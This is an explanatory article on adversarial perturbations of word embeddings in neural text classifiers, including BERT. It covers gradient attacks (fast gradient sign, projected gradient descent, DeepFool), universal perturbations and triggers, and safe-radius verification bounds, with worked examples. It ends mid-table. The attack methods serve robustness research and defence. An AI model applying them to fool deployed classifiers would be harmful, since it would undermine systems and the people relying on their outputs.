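# Adversarial embedding perturbations in text classifiers and the role of decisive words

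## What does it mean to perturb a text classifier's embeddings?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news item. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute with numbers, so they first convert each word into a vector, a list of numbers called the word's embedding. An embedding perturbation is a vector added to one or more of these embeddings. Someone with access to the network's internals can choose a perturbation that changes the label without changing any words in the text.

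The idea came from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied inputs that a model misclassifies, often with high confidence, even though they differ only slightly from inputs it classifies correctly. This method is hard to apply directly to text because words are discrete and can't be changed by a tiny amount. The embedding is the first place in a text classifier where such a small change is possible.

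### From words to a label

A classifier splits the review "The acting is good" into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Here each word is one token. The classifier then copies each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, from a table that holds one for every token in the vocabulary. Many models split rarer words into several tokens, so those words have several embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used embeddings of 256 numbers for film reviews, so their classifier would represent these four words with 1,024 numbers.

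After the lookup, the classifier works only with those numbers. Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes the vectors one at a time and updates an internal state at each step. A small additional network then turns the last state into one score per class. BERT, a widely used language model, is a transformer and processes all positions together. Transformers also start from the same kind of lookup table, as Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) describe in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*.

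Suppose the scores come out as 2.1 for positive and 0.6 for negative. The label is the class with the highest score, so the review counts as positive. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, here about 0.82 and 0.18. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of its nearest rival:

$$m = z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $y$ is the predicted class. In the example the margin is 1.5. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

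The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label, so a probability of 0.82 gives a loss of about 0.20, and a probability of 0.3 gives about 1.20. An attacker tries to raise the loss or lower the margin, which are much the same in practice.

The attacker computes a gradient to find out which changes have that effect. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss (or a score, or the margin) changes as each input number rises. For the four-word review, the list has 1,024 entries. The 256 entries for "good" form a vector, and the length of that vector is the word's gradient norm. If the gradient norm of the margin at "good" is 5, moving the embedding by 0.01 in the steepest direction changes the margin by about 0.05. The gradient only describes the slope at the starting point,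 and the slope can change as the embedding moves.

Training also uses gradients. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss while the text stays fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, can compute them for both the weights and the input. Anyone who can train the network can therefore use the same procedure to compute the gradients for an attack.

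### Norms and budgets

If embeddings had only two numbers, an attack could add the perturbation (0.3, −0.4) to the embedding of "good". The L2 norm of this perturbation is its straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. Its L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring the sign, which is 0.4. The attack's budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the greatest length a perturbation may have under a specified norm. The perturbation (0.4, 0.4) also has an L-infinity norm of 0.4, but its L2 norm is about 0.57. Both perturbations are therefore within an L-infinity budget of 0.4, but (0.4, 0.4) exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5.

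It also matters whether the budget applies to each word or to the whole text. If all four words of the review move by (0.3, −0.4), each has moved by 0.5 in the L2 norm, but the four changes joined into one vector have an L2 norm of 1.0. The L-infinity norm is still 0.4. Miyato and colleagues set a single L2 budget for the joined vector of the whole text. Their film reviews average 239 words, so a review of average length has 61,184 numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the number of inputs matters in a linear model. Under a fixed L-infinity budget, the effect on the output can grow in proportion to that number, because many tiny changes all push the output the same way.

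Finally, how much a perturbation matters depends on the scale of the embeddings. A shift of 0.5 that is large relative to vectors of length 1 is trivial relative to vectors of length 100. Miyato and colleagues realised that a network could make perturbations insignificant during training by learning longer embeddings. To prevent this, they rescaled the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one, weighting each word by its frequency. Epsilons from two different papers are comparable only if the norm, the set of words and the scale all match, and often they don't.

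### Why text differs from images

A digital image often stores each pixel in 8 bits, so it discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. An attacker can change a pixel by one such step and get another valid image that looks the same to a person.

Words can't be changed in such small steps. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in embedding space, and there is usually no word a short distance from "good". There is still a vector there, and the network will compute class scores for it exactly as it does for a real word. The nearest real words are also not always near-synonyms. In the classifier that Miyato and colleagues trained without perturbations, the closest neighbours of "good" were "great", "decent" and then "bad". They attribute this to the language-model pretraining, since "good" and "bad" describe the same nouns and a language model therefore has reason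 to give them similar embeddings.

According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), discrete text is difficult to attack because it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences and there is no gradient with respect to a discrete input. Perturbing the embeddings instead avoids both problems, since we can measure distances between vectors and compute gradients with respect to them. But measuring perturbations by a norm on the embeddings usually leads to invalid and incomprehensible texts unless the attacker adds further constraints, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019).

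Zhang and colleagues name two more differences between text and images. People notice a changed word far more easily than a changed pixel, and a changed word can easily alter what the sentence means. For example, deleting a negation reverses the sentiment of a review. Guo and colleagues make the same point with an insertion, since adding the single token "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. The usual test of a perturbation is whether a person would still give the altered version its original label. A person can look at an altered image and confirm that it still shows a panda, but a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any text a person could read, in which case the test can't be applied.

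### Who can perturb an embedding, and what for

Researchers usually classify attacks by what the attacker knows. Xu and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and black-box if it can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Embedding perturbations require another distinction, between reading the numbers inside a network and changing them while it runs.

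A continuous attack changes the embeddings directly and leaves them changed. The attacker needs gradients to choose the perturbation and a way to insert the result after the lookup table. Someone who types into a web form has neither, while someone who runs a downloaded classifier on their own computer has both but can fool only their own copy. The threat would be real in a system where one program computes the embeddings and sends them to another, if an attacker could alter them on the way.

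An attacker who cannot feed embeddings directly to a classifier may still perturb them as an intermediate step in changing the words. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, turn a text into embeddings, attack the embeddings with the classifier's gradients, and convert the result back into text. The conversion back into text is difficult. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises an earlier method that replaced every token with the word nearest to its perturbed embedding, because the output was incoherent. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, instead restrict the perturbation from the start to directions that lead from the current word towards other real words, in practice about ten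 of its nearest neighbours.

Guo and colleagues use another way to avoid vectors that match no actual token. At each position in the text, they place an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability of choosing each token. They adjust these probabilities by gradient descent and then draw tokens from them, so the attack produces ordinary text. The search needs white-box access to a classifier, but that classifier need not be the one under attack. Guo and colleagues also tested the texts they had drawn on other classifiers, from which they needed only the output labels. Substitution attacks, which swap words and may not use embeddings at all, likewise produce text that a person can judge.

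The remaining use involves no attacker. A classifier's owner has full access to it and can perturb embeddings to measure or train it. Xu and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at an input as the norm of the smallest perturbation that makes it err. For a correctly classified text, with distance measured in embedding space, this is the safe radius, the distance from the text to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) use embedding perturbations to measure changes to words. For a text with some words replaced, they raise an L2 budget in steps of 0.01 until a perturbation of the original embeddings shifts the classifier's output about as much as the replacement did. They use that budget as the size of the replacement, which is otherwise hard to quantify.

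Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed embeddings to improve their performance on ordinary, unaltered text. They wrote that the method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because the perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Sato and colleagues repeat this disclaimer when they build on the method. The assumption about access is sound for a service that accepts only text, but not when the adversary has the model's weights. The disclaimer also describes only the purpose of the training, and whether such training helps against changed words is a separate, empirical question.

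### Decisive words

A word is decisive for a classifier if removing or replacing it lowers the score of the predicted class more than removing or replacing most other words in the text. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that choose which words to change in this way, by comparing the text's score with and without each word. If deleting "good" from the example review lowers the positive score from 2.1 to 0.4, and deleting "acting" lowers it only to 1.9, then "good" is decisive and "acting" is not.

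A word is decisive for a human reader if removing or replacing it would change the label the reader gives, or leave the reader unsure. "Good" passes this test too, because replacing it with "bad" gives "The acting is bad", which is a negative review. But a word can be decisive for a classifier without being decisive for a reader. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a commercial sentiment service changed its label for a text from negative to positive when "Excellent" replaced the word "I". Few readers would have said that "I" carried the opinion. The example also shows that the definition is loose, because the effect of a replacement depends as much on the new word as on the one it replaces.

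Li and colleagues give an example that shows the same thing for topics, a news item about Apple's plan to recall about 28,000 rechargeable batteries used in its PowerBook notebooks. For a reader, the decisive words are surely "PowerBook", "batteries" and "notebooks", which make it a technology story. A BERT classifier also labeled it Sci/Tech, at 100%. A substitution attack then replaced five words, including "Apple" with "Mitt" and "Product" with "Commodities", and the classifier switched to Business at 81%, although "PowerBook", "batteries" and "notebooks" remained. Five random replacements, which also changed "Apple", left the label at Sci/Tech with 90%. Since the attack changed all five words at once, the example can't show which of them was decisive for the classifier. "Commodities" is a plausible candidate because it is a word used in business news.

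Neither definition uses the gradient, whose norm describes the effect of a very small change to an embedding. Deleting a word is a large change, but some methods still use the gradient to estimate its effect. For example, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a technique for detecting altered texts, can rank words by gradient before masking the top ones.

### The datasets

Most experiments on these questions draw on a handful of public datasets.

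| Dataset | Texts | Task | Classes | Typical length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | sentiment | 2 | 220 to 239 |
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | single sentences from film reviews | sentiment | 2 or 5 | about 20 |
| Yelp | customer reviews of businesses | sentiment | 2 or 5 | about 150 |
| AG News | short news items | topic | 4 | 47 |
| DBpedia | Wikipedia entries | topic | 14 | 49 |
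| RCV1 | Reuters news articles | topic | 55 | 153 |

The average lengths for DBpedia and RCV1 come from Miyato and colleagues, and the one for AG News comes from Li and colleagues. For IMDB, Miyato and colleagues give 239 and Li and colleagues give 220. Text lengths vary widely, and the longest RCV1 article in the data of Miyato and colleagues has 9,852 words. The class counts for DBpedia and RCV1 are for particular classification tasks, and both collections contain more categories. None of the six datasets is new, but researchers still use them. For example, *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) covers attacks on three AG News classifiers that label between 91.6% and 95.1% of unaltered texts correctly.

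A longer text gives the attacker more embedding vectors to move. The number of classes also affects an attack. With two classes, only one wrong class is possible for each text. An RCV1 classifier has 54 wrong classes for each text, and the margin depends on the closest of these.

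## How does a gradient-based attack change the prediction?

A gradient-based attack uses the gradient to choose which direction to move the embeddings. The simplest version computes the gradient and moves the embeddings once. Stronger versions move them repeatedly and recompute the gradient after each move.

### The one-step attack

Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$ of $n$ numbers, and write $L(s)$ for the loss on the correct label. The attacker wants the perturbation $r$ that makes $L(s+r)$ as large as possible, with an L2 norm no greater than the budget $\varepsilon$. For a neural network this problem is too hard to solve exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore linearised the loss, which means that they replaced it near the starting point with a straight-line approximation:

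$$L(s + r) \approx L(s) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(s)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $r$, so the attacker only has to maximise the dot product $g \cdot r$. This equals $\|g\|_2 \, \|r\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. It is largest when $r$ points in the same direction as $g$, so that the cosine is 1, and uses the whole budget:

$$r = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

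The loss then rises by about $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$. Miyato and colleagues applied this perturbation to the concatenated embeddings of a text. Their formula has a minus sign because they took the gradient of the log probability of the correct label, which is the negative of the loss. An attacker who works with a score or the margin also moves against the gradient, since the aim is to lower that value.

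Goodfellow and colleagues originally used an L-infinity budget, which lets each number move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. The best choice is therefore to move every number by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This gives $r = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$, known as the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with pixel values between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.25, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images.

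Either attack requires one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a two-class model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, the sign method is exact. The loss is curved, but it always rises as the weighted sum moves toward the wrong class, so the best direction for the attack is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the best direction can change as the perturbation grows.

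### A worked example

This example uses a very small sentiment classifier and the text "the superb film". Each word has an embedding $v$ of two numbers and gets the score $w \cdot v$, with $w = (1, 0)$. The classifier averages the three scores and labels the text positive if the average is above 0. "The" and "film" both have the embedding (0, 0), and "superb" has (2, 2). The word scores are therefore 0, 2 and 0, with an average of 0.667.

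Moving any one word's embedding by a vector $u$ changes the average by $w \cdot u / 3$. The gradient at every word is therefore $w/3$, or (0.333, 0), although only "superb" contributes to the score. Together, the three gradients form a vector of six numbers with an L2 norm of 0.577. Dividing the score by this norm gives the length of the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, 0.667 / 0.577 = 1.155. The attack moves each of the three words by the same amount, $1.155 / \sqrt{3} = 0.667$, in the direction opposite to $w$.

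| Word | Embedding before | Score before | Embedding after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.667, 0) | −0.667 |
| superb | (2, 2) | 2 | (1.333, 2) | 1.333 |
| film | (0, 0) | 0 | (−0.667, 0) | −0.667 |
| Average | | 0.667 | | 0 |

With a budget of 1.0 for the whole text, each word can move by only 0.577, so the score falls to 0.089 and the text stays positive. A budget of 1.2 lets each word move by 0.693, which lowers the score to −0.026 and changes the label. These figures are exact because the classifier is linear, and no other perturbation of the same length would lower the score further. The attack leaves the second number of "superb" at 2 because $w$ gives it no weight, so changing it would use budget without lowering the score.

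### Why random noise is much weaker

A random perturbation of the same length usually has little effect because its direction is nearly orthogonal to the gradient. The change in the linearised loss is still $\|g\|_2 \, \|r\|_2 \cos\theta$, but $\cos\theta$ is close to zero.

If the first coordinate axis points along the gradient, the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1 is the cosine between the noise and the gradient. The squares of the vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent for a random direction, so each square is $1/n$ on average. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$. A text of 50 words with 768 numbers each has 38,400 numbers, which makes the typical cosine about 1/196. Noise of the same length as the attack therefore typically changes the linearised loss by about 1/196 as much, and half the time it lowers the loss. In the six-number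 example above, noise would typically change the loss by about 0.41 times as much as the attack, because there are far fewer dimensions.

Miyato and colleagues make this argument when they compare training on adversarial perturbations with training on noise. They write that in high-dimensional spaces "an average noise vector is approximately orthogonal to the cost gradient". They study how much each kind of perturbation helps training and don't measure how often noise changes a label.

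In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a theorem about label changes that compares the distance to the decision boundary along a random direction with the shortest distance to it. For a linear classifier with $n$ input dimensions, the random distance is greater by a factor of the order of $\sqrt{n}$, with high probability. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the curvature of the boundary is below a limit that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

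Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose the best direction only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The factor then falls to about $\sqrt{n/m}$. For the text with 38,400 numbers, an attacker confined to 384 random dimensions would need a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. So controlling 1% of the dimensions removes most of the disadvantage of noise, at least where the flatness condition holds.

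### Projected gradient descent

The one-step attack relies on the slope at the starting point, but evidence suggests that this slope can poorly predict the effect of the full step. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of their attack to neural networks being nearly linear. Many networks are made up of exactly linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines these pieces along straight lines from an input. It found that networks were more nonlinear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random direction, and that the original and perturbed inputs usually lay on different pieces. The attack can still work, but the predicted rise of $\varepsilon \|g\|_2$ may be quite inaccurate.

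Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It is called descent because it is a standard method for minimising a function, and raising the loss is the same as minimising its negative. With an L2 budget for the whole text, it works as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero, or with a random one inside the budget.
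2. Add $\delta$ to the embeddings and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at that point.
3. Add a short step $\alpha \, g / \|g\|_2$ to $\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the step length.
4. If $\delta$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, multiply it by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$ so that its length is exactly $\varepsilon$.
5. Return to step 2 until the label changes or the attack has used its allotted number of steps.

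Step 4 projects the perturbation back within the budget. If the budget is 0.5 and the steps so far add up to (0.4, 0.4), which has a length of 0.566, the projection shortens the perturbation to (0.354, 0.354). Under an L-infinity budget, the attack instead limits each number to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

Li and colleagues used this procedure on BERT's embeddings for IMDB reviews and AG News items, with 15 steps of length 0.1. Starting from zero, these steps can cover a distance of at most 1.5, so any budget beyond that would go unused. The number and length of the steps therefore have to suit the budget, or a weak attack may make the classifier look robust.

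Repeated steps bring no advantage on the averaging classifier. The gradient is the same everywhere, so with a budget of 1.0 and steps of 0.25, the attack reaches the one-step solution after four steps. Any further step would exceed the budget, and the projection would return the perturbation to the same point.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) shows the advantage on a real network. It reports results for both methods on the same MNIST classifier, with L-infinity budgets and 20 steps for the projected attack. The classifier labelled 98.63% of the unaltered images correctly.

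| Budget | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after 20 projected steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |

The two attacks barely differ at the smallest budget, as expected if the loss is close to linear over such a short distance. The gap widens as the budget grows. At a budget of 0.30, the projected attack reduced accuracy to 0.41%.

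Repeated steps might still end at a local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but lower than somewhere else within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this on image classifiers by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found many separate local maxima, but the final losses for any one image were very similar, so the starting point mattered little. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they allow that rare, much higher maxima may exist. Some of the perturbations they found pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single gradient step cannot do.

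The procedure can also serve other goals. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) describes an attack that changes only the embeddings of a question, aiming to spoil a language model's written reasoning while leaving its final answer correct. This attack differs only in which quantity's gradient the attacker follows and which positions the attacker may change.

### The shortest step to the boundary

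The attacks so far take a budget as given and do as much damage as they can within it. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, developed for images, instead looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(s)$, there is an exact formula:

$$r = -\frac{f(s)}{\|g\|_2^2} \, g$$

where $g$ is now the gradient of the score. In the worked example, $f(s)$ is 0.667 and the squared norm of the joined gradient is 0.333. The ratio is 2, and multiplying the gradient (0.333, 0) at each word by −2 gives the move of (−0.667, 0) found earlier.

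For a network with several classes, DeepFool treats the scores as linear, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats the calculation from there:

1. For each class other than the original one, compute the gap between the original class's score and that class's score. Also compute the gradient of this gap.
2. Divide each gap by the norm of its gradient, which gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary with that class.
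3. Choose the class with the smallest estimated distance and move that far against the gradient of its gap.
4. If the label is still the original one, return to step 1 from the new point.
5. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by a number slightly above 1, such as 1.02, to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

The class in step 3 need not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a news classifier gives an item 3.0 for technology, 2.0 for business and 1.0 for world news. If the gap to business has a gradient norm of 0.5, the estimated distance is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2. If the gap to world news has a gradient norm of 4, the estimated distance is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. DeepFool would then move towards world news, even though it has the lowest score.

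The steps need repeating because the margin can fall more slowly as the attack proceeds. Suppose that moving a distance $t$ in the steepest direction leaves a margin of $1.5 - 2t + 0.5t^2$. The margin starts at 1.5 and falls at a rate of 2, so the first step has length $1.5/2 = 0.75$. The margin is then still 0.28 and falls at a rate of only 1.25, so the second step has length $0.28/1.25 \approx 0.225$. The total distance approaches 1, where the margin is zero, but never passes it, so the final multiplication by 1.02 is needed to cross the boundary.

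DeepFool can also overshoot the boundary. If the margin is $2 - t - t^2$, it starts at 2 and initially falls at a rate of 1, so the first step has length 2, but the boundary is at a distance of 1. The label has changed by the end of that step, so the procedure stops with a perturbation twice as long as necessary. Searching back along the same line would fix this error, but it wouldn't help if the line pointed in the wrong direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) analyses why. The length DeepFool returns is therefore an upper limit on the safe radius.

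In the image experiments, DeepFool found much shorter perturbations than the fast gradient sign method. For GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, their average length was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the sign method. But the comparison favours DeepFool, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the sign method one budget for all images, large enough to change 90% of the labels and therefore larger than many images needed. They also measured both methods in the L2 norm, although the sign method's budget is set in the L-infinity norm. DeepFool took about ten times as long per image.

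In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) applied DeepFool and two versions of the one-step attack to the word embeddings of sentiment classifiers, then converted the perturbed embeddings back into words.

### One vector for every token

The preceding attacks compute a new perturbation for every text. Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, looked for a single vector that raises the loss on most texts when an attacker adds it to the embedding of every token. A universal perturbation for images can cover the whole image because images in a dataset usually share one size. Texts vary in length, so the attacker adds the same vector to each token instead. Once the attacker has the vector, they can apply it to texts outside the search without computing more gradients.

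The search is projected gradient descent over a training set:

1. Start with a vector $\delta$ of zeros that has the length of one embedding.
2. Take a batch of training texts, add $\delta$ to every token in them and compute the average loss.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $\delta$, which combines the gradients from all the tokens, and move $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss.
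4. If $\delta$ is longer than the budget, shorten it to the budget.
5. Continue with further batches, and use texts held back from the search to decide when to stop.

Gao and Oates print a minus sign in one version of step 3 of their algorithm, which would lower the loss. This must be a misprint, since they say they aim to maximise it.

They tested the method on the smaller standard version of BERT, trained separately for four tasks. The tasks are to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA), and whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question (QNLI). The budget is the L2 norm of each token's perturbation, so a 20-token sentence with a budget of 0.2 per token has a total perturbation of $0.2 \times \sqrt{20}$, or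 about 0.89.

| Task | Unperturbed | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.10 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.20 | Random vector, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.823 | 0.704 | 0.585 | 0.931 |
| QNLI | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.499 | 0.915 |
| MRPC | 0.882 | 0.860 | 0.811 | 0.770 | 0.748 | 0.884 |
| CoLA | 0.585 | 0.580 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.168 | 0.578 |

The SST-2 and QNLI figures are accuracies. The CoLA figures are Matthews correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The last column gives the scores after adding one random vector of length 0.2 to every token. This noise hardly changed any of the scores, as expected from the argument about noise.

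The vectors also left most of the relations between tokens intact. Gao and Oates found that, on SST-2 at the largest budget, tokens kept about 84% of their five nearest neighbours on average after the perturbation. The search didn't need much data. With a budget of 0.15 and a simpler optimiser, accuracy was 0.663 when the search used a tenth of the SST-2 training texts and 0.662 when it used nine tenths.

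Giving each token in the vocabulary its own vector weakened the attack slightly on SST-2. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy was 0.608, compared with 0.585 for the single vector. QNLI accuracy was 0.908 with per-token vectors at the same budget. Per-token vectors should be at least as powerful as a single vector, since they could all be equal. The search probably fell short because rare tokens appear in few training texts, which left it little information for choosing their vectors.

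When accuracy is near 0.5 on a two-class task, the vector may be pushing texts of both classes across the boundary, or pushing almost all texts towards one class. The second can happen in the averaging classifier, where adding (−0.667, 0) to every word lowers every text's score by 0.667. Weakly positive texts become negative, and negative texts become more negative. If half the texts are positive, this shift can't reduce accuracy below about 50%, because the classifier still labels the negative half correctly. BERT is not linear, so one vector could affect different texts differently. Gao and Oates don't report accuracy for each class, and their SST-2 and QNLI results are compatible with either explanation.

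A related attack uses real words and handles each direction separately. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for short word sequences that can be placed in front of any text, excluding obvious sentiment words. One three-word sequence reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive SST sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different sequence, "comedy comedy blutarsky", reduced accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. Accuracy for each class shows the effect of a universal attack much more clearly than overall accuracy does.

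More recent work on BERT has used far smaller budgets for training. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) reports that an L-infinity budget of 0.0001 on the embeddings was enough to raise the loss consistently on Banking77, a dataset of questions from bank customers. With 768 numbers per token, that budget allows an L2 norm of at most 0.0028 per token, about one eighteenth of the smallest budget that Gao and Oates tried. If the embeddings in the two experiments are on a similar scale, the loss responds to perturbations much too small to change many labels.

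## How small a perturbation is enough?

The smallest perturbation that changes a label differs from text to text, and it also depends on which words an attacker may move. The safe radius takes both into account. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, define it for a text $x$ and a chosen set $I$ of word positions. Let $B_I(x, \varepsilon)$ contain every point that an attacker can reach by moving the embeddings at those positions a joint distance of at most $\varepsilon$, while all other embeddings stay where they are. If $f$ is the predicted label, the safe radius is

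$$\rho_I(x) = \max\{\varepsilon : f(x') = f(x) \text{ for every } x' \in B_I(x, \varepsilon)\}$$

In the earlier example "the superb film", the average score was 0.667 and the gradient norm at each word was 0.333. The safe radius is 0.667 / 0.333 = 2 if the attacker may move only one word, and 1.155 if the attacker may move all three. The definition counts every point within the distance, most of which match no word, so a text can have a small safe radius even if replacing a word never changes its label.

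### Bounds from above and below

Computing the exact safe radius of a neural network is NP-hard, so in practice it is feasible only for very small networks. Researchers instead look for lower and upper bounds on the radius.

An attack can give an upper bound on the safe radius. If it finds a point at distance 1.2 with a different label, the safe radius can't exceed 1.2. A failed attack doesn't establish a bound, since a better attack might succeed. A verification method can give a lower bound by showing that the margin stays positive at every point within some distance. If verification fails, there may still be no point with a different label within that distance, because the method uses pessimistic estimates.

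No method can check infinitely many points one by one. Many verification methods therefore carry linear bounds through the network, and a very small network is enough to show how. Suppose an attacker adds $(u_1, u_2)$ to one word's embedding, with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$. The network computes $a = u_1 + u_2$ and $b = u_1 - u_2$, replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), and has the margin

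$$m = 2 - \max(0, a) - \max(0, b)$$

1. Find the range of each input to a ReLU. Both $a$ and $b$ lie between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$.
2. Replace each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it on that range. Here $\max(0, a) \le a/2 + \varepsilon$, and the same holds for $b$.
3. Substitute the lines into the margin. Since $a + b = 2u_1$, this gives $m \ge 2 - 2\varepsilon - u_1$, which is at least $2 - 3\varepsilon$.

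The margin is therefore positive for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.667. The true safe radius is 1, where the perturbation (1, 0) brings the margin to exactly zero. The certified radius is smaller because the lines lie above the ReLU everywhere except at the two ends of the range. Using the ranges from step 1 alone would certify only 0.5, because each ReLU could then be as large as $2\varepsilon$. The lines do better because they preserve the dependence on $u_2$, which raises $a$ and lowers $b$ by the same amount and so cancels out. A deeper network repeats the steps at each layer, and the slack tends to accumulate.

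### What the bounds look like for real classifiers

La Malfa and colleagues trained more than 20 classifiers, using LSTMs and convolutional networks (which slide small filters along the text). They computed the lower bounds by adapting two existing tools that use linear bounds, CNN-Cert for the convolutional networks and POPQORN for the LSTMs. Most of their results are for perturbing a single word while the rest of the text stays fixed.

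Monte Carlo tree search provided the upper bounds. It tries replacements at each position, uses random trials to estimate which positions reduce the classifier's confidence most, and then extends these to pairs and larger groups of words. The candidate replacements are the 1,000 or 10,000 words nearest to the original word, and a filter removes those with an unsuitable part of speech. In one case, replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the label from positive to negative.

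The distance to a successful replacement is a valid but loose upper bound on the true radius, because the label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two words, before the new word is reached. For SST with 50-dimensional embeddings from GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors, the average lower bound was 0.053. The average distance to the nearest successful replacement was 0.385, about seven times as large, but this average covers only the roughly 37% of words for which the search succeeded. These two methods can't determine where the true radius lies between the bounds.

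The strongest result is that, for some IMDB reviews, no replacement of any one word can change the label, whether the new word is a synonym, an antonym or nonsense. La Malfa and colleagues found this in convolutional networks with very short embeddings. They rescale the embeddings so that every number lies between 0 and 1, which means two embeddings of $d$ numbers can be at most $\sqrt{d}$ apart, a distance they call the diameter. For these reviews, the lower bound exceeded the diameter.

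This guarantee is unusually broad, but it doesn't extend to two replacements at once. Most reviews probably don't qualify for it either, because the average lower bound on IMDB with embeddings of 10 numbers was 2.13, below the diameter of 3.16. The classifiers also saw at most 100 words of each review and labelled only about 79% of reviews correctly.

The radius shrinks quickly as more words are allowed to move. On AG News with 50-number GloVe embeddings, the average L-infinity lower bound was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five. These values are close to 0.040 divided by the number of words. A linear classifier whose words all have equal gradients would show the same pattern, because each extra word gives the attacker another 50 values to shift by the full budget. Under an L2 budget, the radius would be divided only by the square root of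 the number of words, as it was in "the superb film", where it fell from 2 to 1.155.

### Do longer embeddings make a classifier easier to attack?

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that robustness falls by one to two orders of magnitude as the embedding dimension increases. The table gives their average L2 lower bounds for perturbations of one word, using embeddings trained together with the classifier.

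| Numbers per embedding | SST accuracy | SST bound | SST bound divided by diameter | IMDB accuracy | IMDB bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 | 0.278 | 78.9% | 1.358 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 0.449 | 0.141 | 78.8% | 2.134 |
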